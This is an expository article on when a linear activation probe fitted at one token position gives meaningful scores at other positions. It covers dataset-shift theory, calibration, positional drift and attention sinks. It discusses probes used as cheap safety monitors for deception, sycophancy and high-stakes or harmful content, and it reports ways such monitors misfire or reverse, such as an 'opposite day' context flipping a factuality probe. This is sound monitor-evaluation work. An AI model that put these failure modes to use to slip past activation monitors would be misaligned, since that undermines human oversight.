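# When a linear probe trained at one token position can be trusted at other positions

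## What a linear probe is and why it gets applied at every token

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for some property of the text, such as whether a review is positive or a reply is deceptive. Researchers use probes to study what a model represents, and developers use them as monitors that need little compute. To fit a probe, they collect labelled texts and usually take one activation from each, often at the last token. They can then run the probe on any other token, because every activation in a given layer is a list of the same length. Running it on every token produces a series of scores, which people display as a heat map or use to trigger an alarm.

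A linear probe can compute a score at any token, but it is much less clear whether a score at the fifth token means the same thing as a score at the last one. That depends on what the activations contain, how the probe was trained, and how the score will be used.

### Activations and causal attention

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers: 8,192 of them in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 80 in that model. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream:

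activation of token t after layer L = embedding of token t + everything layers 1 to L have added at position t

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that token t draws only on tokens 1 to t. The model generates text from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet when it computes the earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that, as a result, the intermediate vectors attention needs from past tokens never change, so software can store and reuse them.

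The same holds for activations. If two texts open with the same ten words, their activations match throughout those words, and so do the scores of any probe, whatever the texts go on to say.

Only the last position has access to the entire input, which makes it the natural place to look for anything that depends on all of it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. In an experiment in *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear classifiers identified the task a text belonged to with 47–57% accuracy at the first token and 82–90% at a late one. Each was a refitted probe, meaning a new probe trained and tested at its own reading position (the position where someone applies it). The gap therefore comes from information that the early activations lack, so better weights would not close it.

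### How a probe gets its weights

A linear probe scores an activation h as w·h + b. The vector w defines a direction, the dot product w·h measures how far h lies along it, and b shifts the zero point. Most probes use one of two methods to find w.

The simpler method is the difference of class means, which sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. A natural choice of b is −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2, which puts zero halfway between the two class means. This method ignores how widely the examples scatter, which can make the probe less accurate. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two independent coordinates, and the variance within each class is 1 on the first coordinate and 100 on the second. The method weights both coordinates equally, so noise from the second dominates the score.

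*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. In the toy case, this shrinks the noisy coordinate's weight a hundredfold. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

Logistic regression, the other standard recipe, turns the score into a probability first:

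p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. For the Gaussian classes just described, the ideal direction for logistic regression is the covariance-adjusted one, though a trained probe can learn a different direction when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also rescale every activation coordinate to zero mean and unit variance before fitting, and apply the same rescaling to new samples.

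Some theory helps explain why a linear score can be enough. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) shows that training a model to predict tokens can, under certain compatibility conditions, arrange its representations so that linear scores approximate the evidence for a class. The probe's remaining error then comes partly from the model and partly from having few labels.

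All of these recipes compute their means and scatter from activations at the training position, the position used to fit the probe. The formula for p returns a number between 0 and 1 for any vector, including vectors unlike anything in the training set, so its output will look like a probability at every token.

### Ranking well, deciding badly

People judge probes by three different yardsticks, and a good result on one says little about the others.

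AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a value below that means the ranking is reversed. Accuracy is the fraction of examples classified correctly when every score above a chosen threshold counts as positive. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts it scores near 0.8 are positive.

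Suppose a probe gives two positive texts scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and two negative texts 0.10 and 0.05. Its AUROC is 1 because both positives score higher than both negatives. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels every text negative, so its accuracy is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises its accuracy to 100%, but the scores are still badly calibrated as probabilities. Conversely, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated but can't rank the texts.

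Real probes show milder versions of this. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where a model's actions could have serious consequences. Average AUROC over six test datasets exceeded 0.91, but when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would deploy. The probabilities were also mostly too low, so McKenzie and colleagues stopped short of treating 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty and instead passed cases near the median score to a larger model. Bajwa and Poesio rely mainly on AUROC, partly because they found no threshold that was comparable between fitting methods or between training data and new data.

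These difficulties arise without any change of position, since each score covers a whole text. Even then, the probes' scores are hard to interpret as more than a ranking.

### Three labels a token can carry

A token's label can describe the whole sequence, the token or the phrase around it, or something that has yet to appear. In practice, the same token would often get a different label depending on which of these the label describes.

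Bajwa and Poesio train their high-stakes probes on all the content tokens of a message because high stakes are a property of a situation. For sycophancy, which occurs only in a reply, they leave out the user's turn. Whole-sequence and local labels can differ greatly. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) labelled about 29,000 responses at several levels of detail and found that in harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 46% of sentences and 33% of words counted as harmful. (The word figure is rough because they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives of each harmful sentence.) Labels can also describe future tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict the token a model will generate several positions later, such as the rhyme word of a line it has not yet begun.

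A sweep applies one unchanged probe to every token of a sequence. In doing so, it changes the kind of label the probe is used to predict, and nothing in the output shows the change. Suppose someone trains a probe on the last tokens of restaurant reviews, with the label "this review is positive", and sweeps it over "The food was cold but we loved it." The scores below are invented.

| Token | Score | Whole review | This word | Sensible forecast from the text so far |
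|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.55 | positive | neutral | about the usual share of positive reviews |
| cold | 0.10 | positive | negative | probably negative |
| but | 0.40 | positive | neutral | open |
| loved | 0.93 | positive | positive | probably positive |
| . | 0.96 | positive | neutral | positive |

The probe was trained at the full stop, where a forecast of the review's label agrees with the actual label because the review is complete. At "cold", the two disagree. With the same w and b, the probe outputs 0.10 there, which is wrong about the review, right about the word and reasonable as a forecast.

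Causal attention makes this unavoidable. Another customer might write "The food was cold and the waiter was rude." Up to "cold", both reviews produce identical activations, so they get the same score, although one is positive and the other negative. At that token, a probe can at best forecast how often reviews with this opening turn out positive, and fitting on last tokens doesn't train it to do that. The swept score may track this forecast, the local word, or neither, and determining which requires labels of the matching kind.

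### Why people sweep anyway

A probe trained on one token per text needs only one label per text, which is easier to get than a label for every token. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ADTGuard* that most public safety datasets carry one label per response, and that marking by hand where harm begins is expensive. Copying the response's label onto every token marks harmless openings as unsafe. Fitting the probe on one token per text avoids that error, and the probe can still score every token.

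Heat maps also seem useful for finding where a behaviour occurs. In one request that McKenzie and colleagues visualise, "money" and "launder" score highest for high stakes, and a person would have highlighted the same words. In another, "jammer" scores high, but their probe also learned how much weight to give each token, and it puts most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so it classifies the request as low stakes. A token's score can therefore conflict with the classification of the whole text, even when training used every token.

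Monitoring is another reason to apply a probe at every token. A chatbot's users see its words as it writes them, so a check that waits for the last token comes too late. Probes suit monitoring because the model has already computed the activations, and each extra score takes one dot product. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Some probes are designed from the start to work on unfinished text. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) makes a prediction at the end of every sentence of a model's reasoning, using only that sentence and earlier ones, and its training labels are also placed at sentence ends.

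The less careful version can take only one software setting. lmprobe's *Language Model Probe Library*, an open-source Python package, uses the last token by default, and its documentation advises users who want real-time monitoring to "train on a stable representation but score every token". Setting `inference_pooling="all"` returns a probability for each token, while `"max"` keeps the highest score, so users can flag a text if any token triggers.

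Sadeghi and Becker measured how much performance drops after a switch of this sort. They fitted directions at the last token for two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) in three models, and AUROC at that token ranged from 0.957 to 0.983 on held-out texts. When they scored every token and kept the maximum, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six cases. This is evidence against using a last-token direction at other positions, but they did not test a direction fitted across all positions, so how well a probe trained on all tokens would do remains unknown from their results.

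### Four uses of a score

How much of this matters depends on the use.

The least demanding use of a probe is ranking texts by their scores at one position, such as the last token of each text or the tenth. If every score at that position is too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so AUROC measured at that position is the right evidence for this use.

Every heat map compares scores across positions, so the scores need a common scale along the sequence. Good rankings at each position separately don't guarantee one. Suppose something unrelated to the label raises the score at the fifth token of every text by 2. AUROC stays the same at every position, but the fifth token now looks brighter in every text's heat map.

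The score can be read as a probability only if it has been calibrated at the position where it is read, against a specified label. For the 0.10 at "cold", this requires first deciding whether the score should give the probability that the review is positive, given its opening, or the probability that the word "cold" is positive.

An alarm that compares the score with a threshold at every token has 500 chances to go off wrongly during a harmless 500-token reply. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how severe this problem can be for a detector that keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, and so is more than a linear probe. The detector was evaluated by F1, which combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that were correct. When trained on whole-response labels, it reached an F1 of 0.84 on one benchmark if judged by its last-token score, but only 0.51 if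 any flagged token counted as an alarm. Supervising earlier tokens as well during training raised the any-token figure to 0.83 and barely changed the last-token figure.

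## Three ways positions can differ and what each does to a probe's score

A probe used at a new position is a classifier trained on one population of activations and applied to another. Statisticians call a difference between the two populations dataset shift, and they classify it by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. Some shifts make only the probe's threshold wrong, while others also worsen its ranking of examples or even reverse it.

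Let h be an activation and y its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The subscripts "train" and "read" mark the training position and the reading position. At either one, the joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(h, y) = p(h) · p(y | h) = p(y) · p(h | y)

### Covariate, prior and conditional shift

Under covariate shift, different activations occur at the two positions, but any given activation implies the same thing about the label:

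p_read(h) ≠ p_train(h), while p_read(y | h) = p_train(y | h)

Suppose a probe marks the tokens of emails that belong to a person's name. Names cluster in greetings and signatures, so the activations at the third token and the thirtieth have different distributions. If an activation that signals a name with 90% probability at the third token also does so at the thirtieth, this is covariate shift. A probe that had learned p(y | h) exactly would stay correct, but a real probe learns an approximation that fits best where training activations were common and may fit badly elsewhere. Importance weighting addresses this by weighting each training example by the density ratio p_read(h)/p_train(h). Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that this ratio can grow without limit.

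Under prior shift, the share of positives changes, but each class keeps its own distribution of activations:

p_read(y) ≠ p_train(y), while p_read(h | y) = p_train(h | y)

Unsupported claims in long summaries are a likely case of prior shift. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) cut summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source document supported each small factual claim. For Llama-3.1-8B summarising Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, the average score was 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last. Positives for a probe that detects unsupported claims would therefore probably be more common late in the summary. The pattern depends on the model, since Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.73 to 0.83 with 3,000-token texts. Prior shift also requires unsupported claims to produce the same activations early and late, and these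 scores can't establish that.

Under conditional shift, the same activation calls for a different answer:

p_read(y | h) ≠ p_train(y | h)

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. They fitted a probe for factual answers at the "Yes" or "No" token of simple science questions. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed, the probe, applied at the same kind of token, scored false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual.

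The three definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, a new share of positives also changes p(y | h) unless the activations determine the label with certainty. In that case, p(y | h) stays at 0 or 1, and the change counts as both prior and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this ambiguity by requiring p(h | y) to change under covariate shift. The term conditional shift is most useful for changes in p(y | h) that a new share of positives can't explain. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls a closely related category concept shift and notes that hardly any specific results exist for it, because its definition doesn't determine the new distribution.

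### The best linear probe for two Gaussian classes

A simple model shows what each change does to a score. Suppose the positive activations are Gaussian with mean μ₁, the negative ones are Gaussian with mean μ₀, both classes have covariance Σ, and a share π of the examples is positive. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of the positive class:

log odds = log[π/(1−π)] − ½(h−μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h−μ₁) + ½(h−μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h−μ₀)

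Multiplying out the two squares produces −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h and +½hᵀΣ⁻¹h. These cancel because the classes share Σ, and the rest is linear in h. The log odds therefore equal w·h + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = −½ w·(μ₁ + μ₀) + log[π/(1−π)]

The same formulas give the ideal probe at any position, using that position's means, covariance and share of positives. A frozen probe still uses the values from its training position, so comparing it with the ideal probe at another position shows what goes wrong there.

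| Change at the reading position | Ideal probe there | Frozen probe's AUROC there | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | same w; b moves by the change in log prior odds | unchanged | prior |
| Both means move by δ, with w·δ = 0 | same w and b | unchanged | covariate |
| Both means move by δ, with w·δ ≠ 0 | same w; b falls by w·δ | unchanged | conditional |
| Difference between the means turns | w points in a new direction | usually falls | conditional |
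| Shared covariance changes | w usually points in a new direction | can rise or fall | usually conditional |

The third row, where both classes move together, is a conditional shift because it changes how likely a given activation is to be positive. An activation halfway between the old means was equally likely to be positive or negative at the training position, but after a large upward move it is almost certainly negative. The ranking of examples stays the same, however, so the name of a shift is a poor guide to how much damage it does.

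For numbers, rescale the scores so that each class has a spread (standard deviation) of 1, with the negative mean at −1 and the positive mean at +1. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is 0, and it classifies 84% of each class correctly. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is Gaussian with mean 2 and spread √2. It exceeds zero with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the normal distribution function, and this probability is the AUROC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the general form:

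AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

with d′ the distance between the class means in units of the spread.

If the share of positives falls from 50% to 10% and everything else stays fixed, AUROC remains 0.92, and accuracy remains 84% because the threshold still classifies the same share of each class correctly. But only 37% of the tokens above the threshold are positive, down from 84%, and a token scoring 0.5 has a 23% chance of being positive, down from 73%. The change in Yang and colleagues' summaries is smaller. If their averages were shares of supported claims and nothing else changed, a 50% probability of support that was correct in the first part should be 33% in the last. Anyone who knows the new share can correct the probabilities by adjusting b.

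### An offset shared by both classes

A token's position can contribute to its activation. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each activation into a global mean, a part that depends only on the position, a part that depends only on the text, and a remainder. The positional part is the same for every text, so it raises or lowers all of a linear probe's scores at that position by the same amount.

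Suppose this constant is 3. The class means at the reading position are then +2 and +4 instead of −1 and +1. They are as far apart as before, so AUROC at that position is still 0.92. But if the threshold stays at 0, the probe labels 98% of the negatives as positive, and accuracy falls to about 51%. Raising the threshold to 3 would bring accuracy back to 84%.

Mixing tokens from both positions also hurts the ranking. With equal numbers of positives and negatives at each position, a random positive and a random negative can come from four combinations of positions, each equally likely:

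| Positive token from | Negative token from | Chance that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| training position | training position | 0.92 |
| reading position | reading position | 0.92 |
| reading position | training position | nearly 1 |
| training position | reading position | 0.24 |

The average is about 0.77. The last row is the relevant one for a heat map, because it shows that a negative token at the reading position looks brighter than a positive token at the training position three times out of four. Pooled AUROC is also a poor way to detect this problem, since no offset, however large, could push it below 0.71 in this example.

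The offset can also raise pooled AUROC. Suppose 90% of the positives are at the position with the offset and 90% of the negatives are at the other one. Pooled AUROC is then 0.98, higher than the AUROC at either position, because token position now helps separate positives from negatives. A test that mixes positions should therefore also report AUROC for each position.

Tsatsos found that probes can still rank prompts well when their threshold no longer works, though in this case the dataset changed, not the position. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on one set of prompts and chose the threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in that set. Toxic prompts from a second source scored lower, so this threshold caught only 19–34% of them. The same probes ranked those toxic prompts above ordinary instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

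### When the class difference turns

No new threshold can repair a change in the direction that separates the classes. Suppose the spread is equal in all directions, and the difference between the class means keeps its length but turns by an angle θ. The frozen weights still point along the old difference, so the distance between the class means along w shrinks to d′ cos θ while the spread stays the same:

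AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

With d′ = 2, and with the midpoint between the classes staying on the threshold, this gives:

| Angle | AUROC of frozen probe | Accuracy of frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 84% |
| 30° | 0.89 | 81% |
| 60° | 0.76 | 69% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 50% |
| 120° | 0.24 | 31% |
| 180° | 0.08 | 16% |

A refitted probe would reach 0.92 at every angle, so the entire drop in score comes from keeping the old weights. The drop is slight at small angles, but beyond 90° the ranking reverses and the frozen probe does worse than guessing.

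The angle between two class differences can mispredict how much a probe loses, so a loss read off this table from the angle between positions should be treated with caution. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two further-trained versions of each, always averaging the activations of the last eight prompt tokens. In the four models distilled from a stronger reasoning model, the class difference had turned by 30° to 35°. The cosine rule predicts that a frozen probe keeps 82–86% of the class separation d′ that a refitted probe finds, but the measured figures were 88–98%, and AUROC changed by about 0.01 at most. For the instruction-tuned versions, the rule predicted too much loss in some cases and too little in others. These probes moved between models at fixed positions, so the angles don't show how far the class difference turns when the position changes.

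The reason is that real activations don't scatter equally in all directions. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

AUROC = Φ( w·Δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Δ is the difference between the class means at the reading position and Σ is the covariance there. Take two coordinates, with variance 1 in the first and 100 in the second. At the training position the classes differ by 2 in the first coordinate only, so the probe ignores the second. At the reading position they still differ by 2 in the first coordinate and now also by 3.46 in the second. The difference has turned by 60°, yet the frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.92. A refitted probe would gain less than 0.01, because the second coordinate is so noisy.

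### A bound on the error at a new position

Activations need not be Gaussian. For arbitrary distributions, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limit how badly a classifier from one population can do on another. In the terms used for positions, their bound is

error_read(f) ≤ error_train(f) + ½D + λ

Here f is any linear probe with a threshold, and its error is the share of activations it misclassifies. The first term on the right is f's error at the training position.

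D measures how much the two sets of activations differ, based on the predictions of linear probes. Any two probes' predictions differ on some share of the activations at each position. D is twice the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of probes. It depends only on the probes' predictions, so estimating it requires no labels.

The last term is the combined error of the best single probe for both positions:

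λ = the smallest value of error_train(f) + error_read(f) over all linear probes f

To prove the bound, let f* be that best single probe. At the reading position, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½D more often than at the training position, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. So f's error at the reading position is at most the sum of its error at the training position, f*'s errors at both positions, and ½D.

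The λ term captures everything about what the activations mean. If the direction of the class difference turns by 90° in the equal-spread example, the best single probe for both positions points halfway between the old and new directions and is right 76% of the time at each position, so λ is 0.48. If the two classes swap places, a probe's accuracy at one position equals its error rate at the other, so λ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

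But a small λ doesn't mean the frozen probe is accurate at both positions. Suppose the offset of 3 in the score comes with an offset of 10 in a second, equally noisy coordinate that is irrelevant to the label. A probe with weights proportional to (10, −3) cancels the two offsets and is right 83% of the time at both positions with a single threshold. The frozen probe, with weights proportional to (1, 0), is right only 51% of the time at the reading position. In this case, it makes sense to train a new probe on both positions.

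The bound is much better as an account of what can go wrong than as a number to report. The complete theorem adds a term for estimating D from m activations at each position:

4 √( (2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v measures how flexible the classifiers are. For linear probes on activations of 8,192 numbers, v is 8,193. With 100,000 activations from each position and δ = 0.05, the term is about 5.7, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting the term below 0.1 takes roughly half a billion activations from each position. The theorem covers only misclassification, not AUROC or calibration.

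### What unlabelled activations leave open

Estimating λ requires labels from both positions. Without labels at the reading position, even millions of unlabelled activations are not enough in general, as a simple construction shows.

In the earlier example, the probe's scores cluster around −1 and +1. The frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.92 if the labels at the reading position match those at the training position, and 0.08 if they are reversed. The activations and the share of positives are the same in both cases, so no histogram, mean, covariance, cluster plot or other calculation on unlabelled activations can tell the two cases apart.

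Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a version of this for probabilities. Suppose the unlabelled data at the new position is a single input, repeated, that is positive with probability 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in another. A method that receives the same data in both worlds must output the same number, and any number is at least 1/4 away from one of the two correct answers. They also simulated conditional shift using the confidence scores of language models that judge answers. They kept the distribution of scores fixed and reversed how the labels depended on the scores. Even with the exact weights, reweighting the training examples left the mean squared error of the probabilities unchanged at 0.314.

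Complete reversals may be rare, but *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) contains a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose activations have two features, and the label depends only on the sign of the second. In the training data, the features always have opposite signs, so a probe can reach perfect accuracy with either one. In the new data, they always have the same sign, so a probe that used the second feature is still perfect, while one that used the first is wrong every time. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both datasets, so neither probe's histogram of scores changes. Plotting the two features together would show a change, but not whether it had ruined the probe.

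Assuming covariate shift doesn't solve the problem either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place training examples labeled 0 at odd multiples of a small number, and new examples labeled 1 at the even multiples in between. No threshold on the line can separate the two sets well. Covariate shift holds because no point appears in both sets, so no point changes its label. Yet a threshold that is perfect on the training examples gets nearly every new example wrong. The paper's theorems show that, without labels from the new population, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and a small D, or under covariate shift and a small λ.

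Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), it is impossible to distinguish prior shift from covariate shift using unlabelled data alone.

Labeling 20 positives and 20 negatives at the reading position can rule out the worst cases. With that many labels, an estimated AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 0.92 from 0.08. Distinguishing 0.92 from 0.88 takes around 200 positives and 200 negatives.

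### Why shared weights don't guarantee covariate shift

The covariate shift assumption should arguably hold across positions in a language model. Each layer applies the same weights at every token, so the same vector within a layer should mean the same thing at every position.

The shared weights guarantee that identical openings produce identical activations, but the label can depend on what comes afterwards. Suppose someone trains a probe on the last tokens of restaurant reviews, and perhaps 95% of the reviews that consist entirely of "The food was cold" are negative. Among longer reviews that begin with the same four words, perhaps only 70% are negative, since some writers go on to praise the place. The activation at "cold" is the same in both groups, but the correct probability of a negative review is 95% at the end of a review and 70% in the middle of one, which is a conditional shift.

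When the openings differ, activations hardly ever match exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in standard models with randomly initialised weights, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. Training by gradient descent preserves this property, and billions of comparisons in six models found no exact matches. The activation at any token is the last-token activation of the text up to that point, so a full activation in effect identifies that text. If no training text is also the opening of another text, the activations at the two positions never coincide. Covariate shift then holds only trivially, as it does for the odd and even multiples. Tasche notes that any two populations without overlap satisfy the definition, and that nobody can learn the right answers for the second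 from the first. A probe that works across positions must therefore rely on nearby activations having similar labels, a further assumption that may be false.

A user of a probe also reads only the score s = w·h + b, not the full activation, and many different activations share a score. Even if p(y | h) is the same at both positions, the meaning of a score can change, because

p(y | s) = the average of p(y | h) over the activations with score s at that position

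Suppose two kinds of activation both score 1, but the first has a positive label 90% of the time and the second 30%. If the first kind makes up 80% of the activations with that score at the training position, a score of 1 means a 78% chance of a positive label. If it makes up only 20% at the reading position, the chance is 42%. Johansson and colleagues give the general formula. Tasche proves that covariate shift in the activations is guaranteed to carry over to the scores for every new population that the training data cover only if the score keeps all the information the activation contains about the label.

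The ideal probe for the two Gaussian classes meets this condition because the log odds depend on h only through w·h. That is why an offset with w·δ = 0 did no harm there. A real probe that misses some of the relevant information doesn't meet it. Prior shift doesn't require this condition, because if each class keeps its distribution of activations, it also keeps its distribution of scores. But a positional offset along w changes the distribution of activations within each class, so the prior-shift assumption no longer holds.

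Checking what a score means at a new position is easier than defending any of these assumptions. One can label tokens at that position, group them by score, and count the positives in each group.

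## Measuring how activations change along a sequence

The distribution of a language model's activations keeps changing as a text goes on. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured this change in two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At later positions, the activations spread over more directions. The similarity between a token's activation and those of its recent predecessors also depended on their position in the text. Both results are evidence of drift. The preceding 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, but this result is mostly about how well context predicts an activation, not about drift.

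To count directions, Lubana and colleagues took the activations at one position from many texts, scaled each to length 1, and compared every pair:

effective dimension at position t = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between different texts' activations at t)

The effective dimension is k if the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, and 1 if they all point the same way. As a control, the team randomly shuffled each text's activations across its positions to build a stationary surrogate, meaning artificial data whose statistics don't depend on position. The effective dimension rose steadily in the real data and stayed nearly flat in the shuffled data, so the rise depends on the order of the tokens.

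It is less clear that the rise comes from activations holding more concepts, because the measure doesn't subtract the mean. If half of every activation's squared length lies along one direction shared by all texts, the measure can't exceed 4, however varied the other half is. A shared component that shrinks along the text would also raise the measure. These two changes affect a probe differently, because a changing mean can shift its scores, while a changing spread can make them harder to tell apart.

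The second measure was the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the activations of the tokens 5 to 20 places earlier. Its surrogate replaced every similarity with the average for that distance, which removes any dependence on position. The real similarities varied with position in the text.

For the 80% figure, Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so 500 random directions would capture only about 12% of the variance. But a sequence can be highly predictable from its own past and still have the same distribution at every position, so the 80% figure doesn't show drift. It matters more for sample size, because neighbouring tokens repeat much of each other's content. 500 tokens from one text therefore give much less information than 500 independent examples, and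 anyone measuring drift should use the number of texts as the sample size.

### The first token is a special case

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the first token's activation at every layer depends only on which token it is, because under causal attention it attends only to itself. The Llama and Mistral models they studied automatically put the same start marker before every text. A probe gives that marker the same score every time, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. The Qwen model they studied adds no marker, so the probe's score at the first position depends on the text's first word or piece of a word.

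The first token's activation also looks unlike the others. Work from 2023 and 2024 described attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, and "massive activations", which are a few coordinates of a token's vector with values orders of magnitude above the rest. The two often occur together. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested whole vocabularies in seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% of tokens produced massive activations when placed first. The same tokens rarely produced them later in a text, although full stops and newlines sometimes do.

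One or two early layers add the extreme values to the residual stream, which carries them forward until late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear near the end, so a probe on a middle layer will encounter them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer, and that their direction is stable from then on. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they appear once a single input coordinate passes a certain level. As a result, a position can have a few vectors with enormous norms and many with ordinary ones. The average norm can hide this difference, so it's worth plotting all the norms.

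Standardising the activations can make the problem worse. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 at the training position and a value of 2,000 at the first token. After standardisation that value is about 1,000, so a probe weight of only 0.01 on that coordinate moves the score by about 10.

A model can also have sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation steps, and one variant cut the largest value from 3,818 to 92 while a standard measure of sink frequency fell only from 46% to 42%. Because a model with sinks can have ordinary norms, the norms need checking for each model.

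### Position information in deeper layers

Many open-weight models encode position with rotary embeddings (RoPE), which give attention only the distance between two tokens. Their activations still carry information about absolute position, which Ruscio and colleagues traced to two sources.

One source of position dependence is the causal mask. The attention weights at each token sum to 1 over that token and all earlier ones, so the average weight shrinks along the text. A head that attends equally to every available token gives the first token 1/5 of its weight at the fifth token and 1/100 at the hundredth. The other source is the residual stream, which already contains position-dependent information from earlier layers, much of it originating in the first token. The effect of absolute position on attention was strongest in the first five tokens, fell about fourfold over the next seven, and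 halved again by token 25. These figures describe attention, so they are only indirect evidence about a probe, but they suggest measuring early positions closely.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* gives a more direct measure by isolating the part of each activation that depends only on position. On web text, the size of this part relative to the activations (after subtracting the global mean) was 0.84 in GPT-2 and only 0.14 in Llama 2. It was less cleanly separated from the part that depends on the text in Llama 2, where the average cosine similarity between the two parts was 0.19, compared with 0.05 in GPT-2. In both models the positional part followed a smooth curve in roughly ten dimensions, so measurements at a couple of dozen positions, closely spaced at the start, should be enough to trace it.

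*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) argues that no split into subspaces can completely separate position from word content, since the two aren't perpendicular even in the input embeddings. If so, deleting the position directions would also damage the word content.

"Position" can also mean more than the token's index. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as combinations of learned features, and found features that track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole context. The sentence and paragraph features were prominent before layer 10, and the whole-context features appeared throughout the model.

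In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) trained linear probes to identify which of 20 positions in a list an item occupied, where chance accuracy is 5%. The probes were about 95% accurate in small models with RoPE in every layer, and 83–84% accurate when only the layers with short-range attention had RoPE. Some recent open-weight models use mixed designs like the second, so drift measured in one architecture may not apply to another.

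An activation read at a fixed position still contains information about other positions. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave models 100 key-value pairs and asked for one value. A linear classifier could identify the requested pair's position in the list almost perfectly from the last token's activation, though pairs in the middle could be located only at later layers. If the evidence for the positive class always came early in the training texts, a last-token probe could learn to detect that position instead of the evidence itself.

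### Punctuation and chat markers

A sweep also covers full stops, commas and the chat-template markers around each message. These tokens mean little on their own, but their activations can be informative. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that punctuation and articles carry a surprising amount of information about the context, and that removing such tokens consistently worsened performance on two benchmarks.

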